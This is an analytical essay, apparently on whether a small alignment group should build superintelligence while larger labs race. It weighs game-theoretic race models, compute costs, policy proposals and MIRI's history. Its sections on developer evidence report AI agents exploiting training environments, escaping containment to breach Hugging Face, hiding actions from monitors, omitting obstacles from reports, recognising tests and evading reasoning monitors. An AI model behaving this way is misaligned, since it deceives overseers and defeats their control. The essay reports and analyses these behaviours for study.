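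The companies have also asked for rules that would apply to everyone. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, coordination between companies and governments, and international cooperation. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. In the sequel of 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and to let authorities block models that posed unacceptable risks.

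A few hours later, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. Regulators or companies could loosen these limits as confidence in alignment grew. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce them.

These proposals are still much weaker than a moratorium. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He said Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed safe AI was possible.

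Google has not announced a comparable delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile report on Amodei's essay, counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes AI start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, who objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it. He thinks rules for companies with many lawyers would let those companies keep newcomers out.

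The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risk but have not agreed to any limits. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, set up what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that under the dialogue the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). After the Shenzhen meeting, he added that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI.

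In Shenzhen, Xi asked for joint work on AI's security risks and on keeping the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump accepted that AI had some bad elements and needed care, but said the United States opposed, and would not allow, any "globalist" regulation that might restrain superintelligence. Only days before, Washington had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

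The rivals have refused a general halt, and no binding rule stops them, but they do not refuse all coordination. OpenAI complains that it lost ground by pausing with no way of knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and Amodei says voluntary restraint by single companies won't be enough. The firmest refusal comes from US President Trump, who had about two years left in his term. That matters for CORAL because a president can change his mind or leave office much faster than mathematicians can finish a theory of agents.

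### Would the other systems be unaligned?

Much of the evidence that alignment is unsolved comes from the developers. OpenAI's investigation of the July incident found that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind it, Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment. This is close to Wyeth's worry about reinforcement learning, because the training rewarded results and the agents found unintended ways to get them.

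OpenAI said it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra for alignment reasons. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond its instructions to complete a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

The successor that OpenAI did release has problems of its own. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the document OpenAI published with the model. On most alignment tests it performed much like GPT-6 Astra, but it more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI rates it "Critical", the top level, for cybersecurity, and "High" for biological and chemical risks and self-improvement. These ratings measure what the model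 could do if somebody misused it or it misbehaved, not how well aligned it is.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, so it relies heavily on containment and monitoring. But METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. According to Exame, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have told Axios that some unreleased models are more capable and harder to control, and that some may never reach the public.

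People draw very different conclusions about superintelligence from findings like these. OpenAI says its models hacked Hugging Face while trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations. If so, the models had no ambitions of their own, and better training and supervision might correct the fault. Amodei thinks safe AI is achievable with more time. Mowshowitz is much more pessimistic. He thinks alignment gets harder with each model, so he takes unchanged alignment scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. He also expects tests to become more misleading as models learn to recognise them.

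Byrnes expects superintelligence to work differently from language models, so he would draw little reassurance or alarm from how those models behave. He thinks it would be far more prone to scheming and deception. If so, even an excellent record with today's models would not carry over to superintelligence.

The findings establish that no leading developer can currently show that a much more capable system would be aligned. The system a developer eventually builds could still be aligned, since the companies have held back a model and interrupted training over these problems. To apply Kosoy's condition, a group has to judge whether the system a rival is about to finish would be aligned, given whatever methods the rival has by then. A group deciding today would have to estimate a probability, and the evidence supports a wide range of estimates.

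Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded what they can understand. That would apply to CORAL's COSI system too, if it worked. Kosoy could reply that a faithful AI doesn't need controlling, but a company that had aligned its model could say the same.

### What would it cost to compete?

Anthropic raised 81 billion dollars when it went public in November 2026, about 200,000 times the roughly 400,000 dollars CORAL spends in a year. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of 1.25 trillion dollars, according to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

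Comparing computing power is more informative, because money matters here mainly for the computation and people it buys. The figures below assume that a group rents Nvidia H100 chips, which are commonly used to train AI, at 2 dollars an hour and uses 40 percent of their theoretical speed, so a dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 come from the research organisation Epoch AI. Byrnes guesses that a human-level system of the new kind would need a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022, and the table uses Google's PaLM to represent those models. The lifetime estimate comes from *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, an essay that disputes forecasts of sudden superintelligence.

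| Training run | Operations | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, as Byrnes guesses | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 3,500 dollars |
| A human brain over 30 years | 10²³ to 10²⁵ | 140,000 to 14 million dollars |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 28 million dollars |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 700 million dollars |

If CORAL spent its whole yearly budget on computation, it could afford about 3 × 10²³ operations. That is a seventieth of what GPT-4's training run used and less than a thousandth of what Grok 4's used. These figures cover only one successful run, and a real project also needs data, engineers and many earlier experiments.

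Building a powerful AI also requires security. When OpenAI set agents to attack its own research systems, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their enclosures and reached the live internet. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems and moved over 100 additional employees into alignment, security and related work. Any careful builder would want to contain a superintelligence based on COSI during testing, and CORAL's two people could not do that on their own.

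Better algorithms make training cheaper. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, CORAL could afford to train a model as good as GPT-4 about four years after GPT-4 appeared. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how large such savings can be with its V3 model of December 2024. It put the cost of the final training run at about 5.6 million dollars, excluding earlier research and experiments. But DeepSeek used about two thousand advanced chips for that run and had a large staff.

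Shared efficiency gains can't put a small group in front, because the large companies use the same methods on far more chips. The gains may even favour those companies. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested many of the improvements in small models and could account for only a small part of the savings that Ho's team had estimated. Most of those savings came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its advantage over the older design grew with the amount of computation. Eight people described the transformer in a 2017 paper, so a small team can invent a better kind of algorithm, but the benefit went mostly to organisations that could afford to run it on a large scale.

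### Could a new algorithm need far less?

Byrnes thinks the next invention could be different, and in *Foom & Doom 1* he defends a version of an old scenario in which a small team builds "a brain in a box in a basement". His main evidence is the human brain, whose design has to fit into a fairly small genome and changed little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet this one design lets people invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack, and that companies make up for this with huge amounts of computation and engineering.

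Once somebody finds that core, Byrnes guesses, a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch. Developers would then need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from a system that is clearly relevant to human-level AI to superintelligence. *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. Byrnes expects little work to remain because an algorithm that can reach human understanding without copying it from text should be able to go further with more training time. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Its designers found it hard to reach the level of a skilled human, but then needed little extra work to make it far stronger.

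If he is right about the cost, CORAL could easily afford the training. But several steps in his argument are doubtful. The brain's existence shows that an efficient algorithm is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can find one soon. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* puts the computation a brain performs over 30 years at 40 to 4,000 times Byrnes's figure in the table. It predicts that human-level AI needs about as much computation as GPT-4, and that superintelligence needs far more. The prediction for human-level AI may be too low, since developers have gone well beyond GPT-4's computation and researchers still dispute whether they have reached human level.

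Another objection, associated with Paul Christiano, is that someone would already have found an algorithm this profitable if it existed. Byrnes admits that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but answers that some simple ideas take a long time to discover. He points out that nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. Alpöge's later proof supports his point that a solution can exist long before anyone finds it. But a language model helped find that proof, and Byrnes expected such models to remain ordinary research tools. If they can help with discoveries of this size, the companies that own the best ones, including versions they won't release, have a good chance of finding the new algorithm too.

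There is also no particular reason to expect CORAL to find that algorithm. Byrnes is thinking of something like the brain's method of learning, whereas Kosoy is looking for a design whose alignment she can prove. COSI still has no algorithm, so nobody can estimate its computing needs, and no computer can calculate the description lengths in its agency score in every case. A practical version would need approximations, which could take a lot of computing power. A rival could find an efficient design that nobody knows how to align before CORAL finds one that people can trust.

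Byrnes's scenario would change the rest of the fourth condition too. He expects tens of thousands of people or organisations to be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known, and he considers it hopeless to regulate researchers who work with toy models and publish their code. A moratorium would then be very hard to enforce. There would also be less warning, because he thinks the step from an AI that seems irrelevant to superintelligence would take two years at most, and possibly almost no time, with no product on sale in between. CORAL can watch for large data centres and public releases, but if a few people with ordinary computers can win, it might never see the rival that is supposed to justify its decision.

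## If others will build anyway, does building improve the odds?

Going ahead is justified only if the world's prospects are better when the group tries to build than when it stays out. That depends on how likely each system is to turn out well, but also on the chance that nobody builds, the chance that the group never finishes, and the effect of its attempt on everyone else. So even if COSI has a 50 percent chance of turning out well and the rival's system has 10 percent, those figures alone don't show that the group should build.

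### A model with invented numbers

Suppose the future can only go well or badly. If the group stays out, there is a probability h that the world agrees on a lasting halt, after which things go well with probability w. Without a halt, somebody else builds a superintelligence, and that goes well with probability u. The overall probability of a good future is

V = hw + (1 − h)u

If the group tries, it has a probability f of finishing before its rivals and before any halt. Its system then turns out well with probability p. If it doesn't finish first, the world's prospects are the same as before, except that the attempt has lowered the probability of a halt by d. The gain from trying is

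gain = f(p − V) − (1 − f)d(w − u)

Here f(p − V) is the benefit from cases where the group finishes first. The rest of the expression is the loss, in all other cases, from having made a halt less likely.

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, if w = 0.8, u = 0.1, h = 0.3 and p = 0.5, then V = 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31. The group therefore needs more than a 31 percent chance of success, about three times the rival's 10 percent, because finishing first also removes the world's chance of a halt.

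| Chance of finishing first (f) | Gain if the attempt doesn't affect a halt | Fall in h that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 percentage points | 0.03 percentage points |
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 3 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 27 |

On these numbers, a group with an even chance of finishing first has a strong case for building, because its attempt would do more harm than good only if it cut the chance of a halt from 30 percent to below about 3 percent. CORAL's chance of finishing first is probably below 1 percent, given its budget. Even at 1 percent, lowering the chance of a halt from 30 to 29.7 percent would cancel the whole benefit.

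Nobody can measure a political effect that small, or even be sure of its direction. A safety group that campaigns for a halt and then starts building gives opponents an easy argument that nobody would comply with one. But governments may never hear of two mathematicians, and if they did, the news might make them regulate sooner. The group still can't dismiss the question because the numbers are tiny, since with 8 billion lives at stake, 0.19 percentage points amounts to about 15 million lives in expectation.

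Raising f wouldn't necessarily help. A group needs money, staff and chips to have a serious chance of finishing first. As it gets them, politicians and competitors will watch it more closely, so d will probably rise too.

The answer is also very sensitive to p. If p is 0.3, it is below V, and trying makes things worse at any f, even if the attempt has no effect on a halt. An optimistic group could easily believe p is 0.5 instead, for the reasons behind the unilateralist's curse. Its attempt would then do more harm the more likely it was to finish first.

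The rival's prospects can also reverse the answer. If u is 0.4, V rises to 0.52, and a system with a 50 percent chance of success no longer improves on it. The group also can't estimate p and u separately, because if human values are easy for a machine to identify, COSI is more likely to succeed, but the large companies' systems probably are too.

### Waiting to see whether a halt fails

Kosoy's fourth condition, which requires that rivals have refused a pause, changes the calculation a great deal. If a halt is impossible, h is zero and V falls to u, or 0.1. Even a group whose system had only a 30 percent chance of success would then improve the odds by building.

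But a refusal today doesn't make h zero, since governments can change their minds. A group could keep working on its theory and start building only once a halt had clearly failed. Let f′ be its chance of finishing first after such a delay. The gain is then

(1 − h)f′(p − u)

With the original numbers, this comes to 0.28f′, compared with 0.19f for a group that starts immediately and has no effect on a halt. Waiting is better unless it reduces the group's chance of finishing first by more than about 32 percent. If p is 0.3, starting immediately does harm, but waiting for a halt to fail still does some good.

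A theory can also improve with time. If p rose from 0.5 to 0.6 during the delay, the group could lose up to 46 percent of its chance of finishing first and still do better by waiting. This matters especially for a theory as unfinished as COSI. But a group may not recognise that a halt has failed until it is too late to build anything. If a cheap new algorithm made superintelligence possible with little warning, as Byrnes expects, f′ could be close to zero.

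The model leaves out some other effects:

- The group's research could change u. If it published something that made the rivals' systems safer, a rise in u of only 0.3 percentage points would do as much good as a 1 percent chance of finishing first. If it leaked something that made them more capable, an equal fall would cancel the benefit.
- Bad futures are not equally bad. A rival's faulty system might leave people poorer and less free, while a faulty COSI system killed everyone, or the reverse.
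- Finishing first may not end the danger, because somebody else could build an unaligned system later. So p has to include whatever an aligned system would do about rivals, which is a moral problem as well as a technical one.

### What happens when another team joins a race

In this model, the other builders carry on as before when the group joins in, but in reality they might cut corners to stay ahead. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first formal models of how AI developers might respond to each other.

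Each of n teams has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's s and causes a disaster otherwise. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, but when μ is small, a team can win by choosing a lower level of safety.

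A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who succeeds when e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting an equally safe rival win is worth se, so the benefit is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the benefit equals the cost, which gives

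s = μ/(en)

or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. The table applies this formula, and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, to a race with μ = 2.

| Probability of disaster | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
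| Every team knows all of them | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely throughout the table, and reducing enmity between them makes it less likely. Information increases the risk because teams learn from it when they are weak or when a competitor is close. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows, and it takes none when the two are level.

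The exception is that adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and if capability matters enough, an extra team makes it less likely that a weak one wins. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

The effect of a small group's entry depends largely on what its rivals know. If they can see that CORAL is far behind, its entry won't matter, because the leader will still base its precautions on its lead over the runner-up. If nobody knows how capable any team is, CORAL's entry adds as much risk as any other team's would. At μ = 2 and e = 1, a sixth team then raises the risk from 60 to 67 percent. This second case is closer to Byrnes's scenario, in which any small group might have found the crucial algorithm.

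However, Armstrong and colleagues gave all the teams the same motives, so each new team is as willing to take risks as the others. A group that refused to cut safety would win less often but cause fewer disasters when it won.

### How much one builder's restraint achieves

In newer models, builders also choose how fast to go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. The first laboratory to reach more capable AI has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys them all. Each laboratory considers only its own share of the losses its speed may cause, so it goes faster than the laboratories would choose collectively.

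Gan starts from an AI Futures Project scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. He then varies the number of laboratories and the rules they follow.

| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 81% |
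| Three laboratories, one of which slows down alone | 57% |
| Three laboratories under a common speed rule | 6% |

When one of the three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing power spent on capability research from 50 to 35 percent. One laboratory's restraint achieves about 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

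These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Under the common rule, laboratories would spend only 0.06 percent of their computing power on capability research, which no real company would accept. If Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. Agreement still helps a lot, but there is less danger to remove.

The 27 percent figure doesn't apply to CORAL, because the model assumes that all laboratories are the same size. If CORAL stayed out, the industry would barely slow down. Its choice would affect the other laboratories mainly by influencing an agreement, which is the effect that d represents.

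The model also suggests that rival laboratories would respond to a better alignment theory by racing faster. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk falls from 75 to 63 percent at the original speed, but to only 66 percent once the laboratories speed up. The theory still helps, but the group would overestimate the rise in u if it assumed that the laboratories would continue at the same pace.

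Where an entrant gets its resources matters too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources. In the model, splitting that pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of doom once one succeeds. If CORAL grew by hiring people who would otherwise have made the large companies' systems safer, it could lower u even without speeding anyone up.

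Competition can also make firms too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms sometimes delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments. Waiting for this reason is sensible only if people can survive the rivals' failures.

### Does a worse catastrophe restrain the racers?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, argues that once a race is under way, even a very large danger won't stop everyone, because each player suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it.

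Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player who deploys first gains 10 if all goes well, but whoever deploys has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster in which each player loses 100. A player who deploys first expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12. A player who waits while the rival deploys expects −20, so deploying is better by 8. If each player would lose 1,000 instead, the figures are −192 and −200, and deploying is still better by 8.

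Both players would prefer that nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy than let the other do it. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region". The region grows as ruin gets worse, because more deployments have a negative expected value while the advantage of going first stays the same. He proposes eliminating it by making developers liable for unsafe deployment or by making the winner share the prize.

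Tan's result depends on ruin being equally likely whoever deploys, whereas Kosoy's case depends on a COSI system being safer than its rival. If COSI's chance of ruin were 10 percent and the rival's 20 percent, the size of the catastrophe would no longer cancel out, and a worse catastrophe would strengthen the case for deploying COSI. If the two systems were equally dangerous, a group that cared only about the outcome for humanity would have no reason to hurry, though a selfish racer would still want the prize.

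Tan also treats the rival's acceleration as given, so neither player can expect the other to slow down in response to its own restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm has gone beyond what that research can handle. When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the danger is high, racing is no longer stable.

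Waiting is valuable in this model because safety catches up while the leader pauses. Faster safety research also makes restraint easier to sustain. The follower keeps racing until it matches the leader. This adds no danger directly, because the danger depends only on the leader's capability, but the leader may end its pause once the follower has caught up. CORAL could therefore work on a weak system without adding to the immediate risk, but could still do harm if the leader noticed it catching up.

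Secrecy makes restraint harder in the model, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which each team chooses its level of safety once, so knowing about a close rival only increases the pressure to take risks. When firms can react over time, they can also use what they know to check that a rival is holding back. Real builders can react, so openness probably helps more than the older model suggests.

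Tan expects smaller disasters to have no deterrent effect, but OpenAI briefly paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack in 2026.

### When holding back serves a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two rival states. Each chooses to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys, and pausing carries none. Whether a state should race depends on the gap between the two, the advantage to the winner, the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and above all how bad losing control would be.

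If that cost is high enough, each state does best by pausing, whatever the other does. If it is low, both race, especially when neither is ahead. If it is in between, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other. The result can also be what the paper calls "Subversion", where the leader pauses because it has a lot to lose and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its assumption that a pause is completely safe favours its conclusion, whereas in the simple model above a halt has a 20 percent chance of ending badly. But a moratorium can be in a state's interest without being perfectly safe, and the paper does show that even selfish rivals won't inevitably race each other.

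Subversion is the result that should worry a small group most. If the large companies paused and CORAL kept building, CORAL would be the laggard. It would build because it trusted its own system, whereas the laggard in the model discounts the danger. But the companies would see only a competitor that had used their restraint to catch up, and they might resume. Unlike a voluntary pause by the companies, the moratorium Kosoy supports would avoid this problem because it would bind CORAL too.

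### Does racing make others race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also start from national self-interest. They take the usual argument for racing and lower its payoffs, which are numbers that matter only for their order, in two steps. They first allow for the extra danger of a race, including war and less time for safety research, and then for the possibility that the winner can't dominate its rivals.

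| Outcome for one country | Usual view | After counting the danger | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the usual view, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the last column, it gains nothing by racing if the rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if the rival races (1 compared with 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, which would weaken even this remaining argument for racing.

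They argue that a country can influence its rival, since racing convinces the other side that restraint is hopeless. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider that case unrealistic.

Kosoy's fourth condition describes almost exactly the case they set aside. Their main argument also applies less to a group as small as CORAL than to the United States or China. It would apply more if CORAL gained enough money and computing power to be a serious competitor.

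Another of their arguments, which applies at any size, is that a technical solution to alignment removes only one of five kinds of AI catastrophe, a takeover by a misaligned system. The others are deliberate misuse, a preventive war, a cascade of smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. A COSI system that served one person faithfully could still do terrible things if that person wanted them, and a frightened government might attack the group before it finished. CORAL's estimate of p should account for these possibilities, so it has to be lower than its confidence in the theory.

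Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar case to American policymakers in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the United States could still avoid provoking it. If they are right, people who regard the race as inevitable underestimate h. But Dung co-wrote all three of these papers about states, so their agreement should count for less than three independent opinions.

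### How people behaved in a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested 338 people in pairs, whereas formal models show what perfectly rational players would do. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

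Unsafe choices added to a player's risk of a setback, which applied only if the player won or tied. A player who always chose unsafe development reached the maximum risk, which the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different groups.

They had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players facing a 90 percent maximum chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 percent.

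The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to choose it more often than players who were ahead.

The effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the full analysis, when both players had just played safe, being ahead made unsafe choices less likely, but the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). It was no longer significant when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimate was in the opposite direction. The response to an opponent's unsafe choice was much more robust. The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions failed, so a new experiment should test them.

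The game also differs from an AI race in that an unsafe player endangered only their own winnings. People might be more careful if their mistakes could kill everyone, or less careful if others would suffer most of the harm. In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading language models played the same game and followed more extreme policies than people did.

The experiment gives some support to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that racing encourages racing. It also suggests a danger for a group that plans to build only when a rival is close. By then the group will be behind and will have watched its rival take risks, and people in that position seem more inclined to take risks themselves. CORAL could guard against this by setting its standards for p well before a rival gets close.

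### Would a rival let a safer group win?

Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs suggest that a careful group could improve a race by giving a less safe company reason to prefer losing to it. If the company wins with safety s, its average payoff is s. If it loses to a group whose system succeeds with probability p, its average payoff is p(1 − e), so it should prefer to lose whenever p(1 − e) is greater than s.

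Suppose a company thinks its own system has a 10 percent chance of success and COSI's has a 50 percent chance, and its enmity is 0.5. Winning the race is then worth 0.1 to the company and losing is worth 0.25, so it should stand aside or even help COSI. If its enmity is 0.9, losing is worth only 0.05, and the company should keep racing.

Companies are unlikely to see themselves in the first position. Amodei, for example, believes Anthropic can build safe AI, and a company that rated its own chances at 60 percent would not give way to a group it rated at 50. To give way, a company would also have to trust a theory that very few people can check. Independent evidence for COSI would therefore make CORAL's estimate of p more reliable and give rivals a reason to believe it.

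Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the entry of a cautious public developer improves welfare in some circumstances. This developer is the closest thing in any of these models to a safety-minded newcomer. But a public developer could have the budget to compete with the large companies, and CORAL does not, so the finding supports a careful government project more than a small private one.

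## How have earlier AI groups used the same argument, and what followed?

CORAL would not be the first small group to enter the race hoping to make it safer. Since the early 2000s, several founders have argued that somebody will build a powerful AI anyway, so careful people should do it well. Most also said what would make them stop or hold back.

### A plan to build the first AI

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. At first it aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed a more intelligent machine would be more moral. By about 2003 he had decided this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to what he called Friendly AI, roughly an aligned superintelligence.

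Yudkowsky explained why a small group might attempt this in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He sorted plans for reducing the danger by how many people have to cooperate:

- A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group defects.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most legislators, voters or countries to act in a particular way.
- A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place.

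Eliezer Yudkowsky considered strategies that need everyone's cooperation unworkable, and thought those that need most people's cooperation took decades and usually failed. He wrote that raising 100 million dollars is hard, but vastly easier than changing global politics.

If the first powerful AI can't do catastrophic damage on its own, and friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones, it is enough for most builders to be careful. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that an AI would improve itself very quickly, so that the first one past some threshold would settle humanity's future. That AI could kill everyone if it were hostile, or prevent hostile successors if it were friendly. One success would then be enough, but it would have to come on the first try and before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

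He also rejected two alternatives. He thought that halting a dangerous technology tends to require unanimity, and that AIs designed never to exceed a fixed level of ability would not help unless they could stop people from building AIs without that limit. He compared the result to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up.

Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate how likely a sudden jump in AI capability was. He recommended preparing for one anyway, because a design that stays friendly through a sudden jump should also stay friendly through slow progress, and the reverse is not true. That is a good reason for strict engineering standards but a weaker one for a small group to build alone, because if progress is slow, outsiders have time to check the design and governments have time to act.

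*SIAI critique*, an undated essay about the institute, argues that well-meaning individuals may have the crucial ideas, but wealthy organisations can read the ideas, buy them or hire the researchers, and then use computers a million times as expensive. The essay therefore calls for a government agency to monitor AI development. DeepMind fits this prediction fairly well. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had long worried about the dangers of AI, and Google bought the company in 2014.

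### The critics of 2012 and 2013

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote an influential early criticism of the institute, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He declined to recommend the institute as a charity.

Karnofsky imagined that the institute had a formal argument that its AI was friendly, that it believed the argument was airtight, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He put the chance of a disaster above 90 percent if the institute then switched the AI on. The argument might contain a mistake or define safety wrongly. The programmers might implement their values correctly and find that those values were catastrophic. The AI might have a flawed model of the world that nobody noticed until the AI had already changed a great deal. Karnofsky conceded that he had no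 tight argument for his figure. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

If the same figure applied to COSI, its chance of success would be below 10 percent, no better than the rival's in the earlier example. But Karnofsky was criticising a plan that included no experiments, and Kosoy's tests on small models would address part of his objection.

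Karnofsky also thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, a tool that advises people and leaves them to act. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. He expected that very capable software could work the same way. Such a tool might even help people design a safe agent later.

Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, replied that a very capable tool would have its own dangers, and that judging its safety would take much the same expertise as building Friendly AI. Events have partly supported each side. Early chatbots behaved much like tools, but companies turned them into agents because customers wanted software that could finish a job. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 showed that such agents can do harm nobody asked for.

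Karnofsky's other main objection was that the theory would be irrelevant by the time anyone built a powerful AI, and he again put the chance above 90 percent. He was at least partly right, since language models came from a line of research the institute had hardly studied. Kosoy tries to avoid this risk by studying agents in general, but until COSI has an algorithm, nobody can tell whether it will suit the systems people know how to build.

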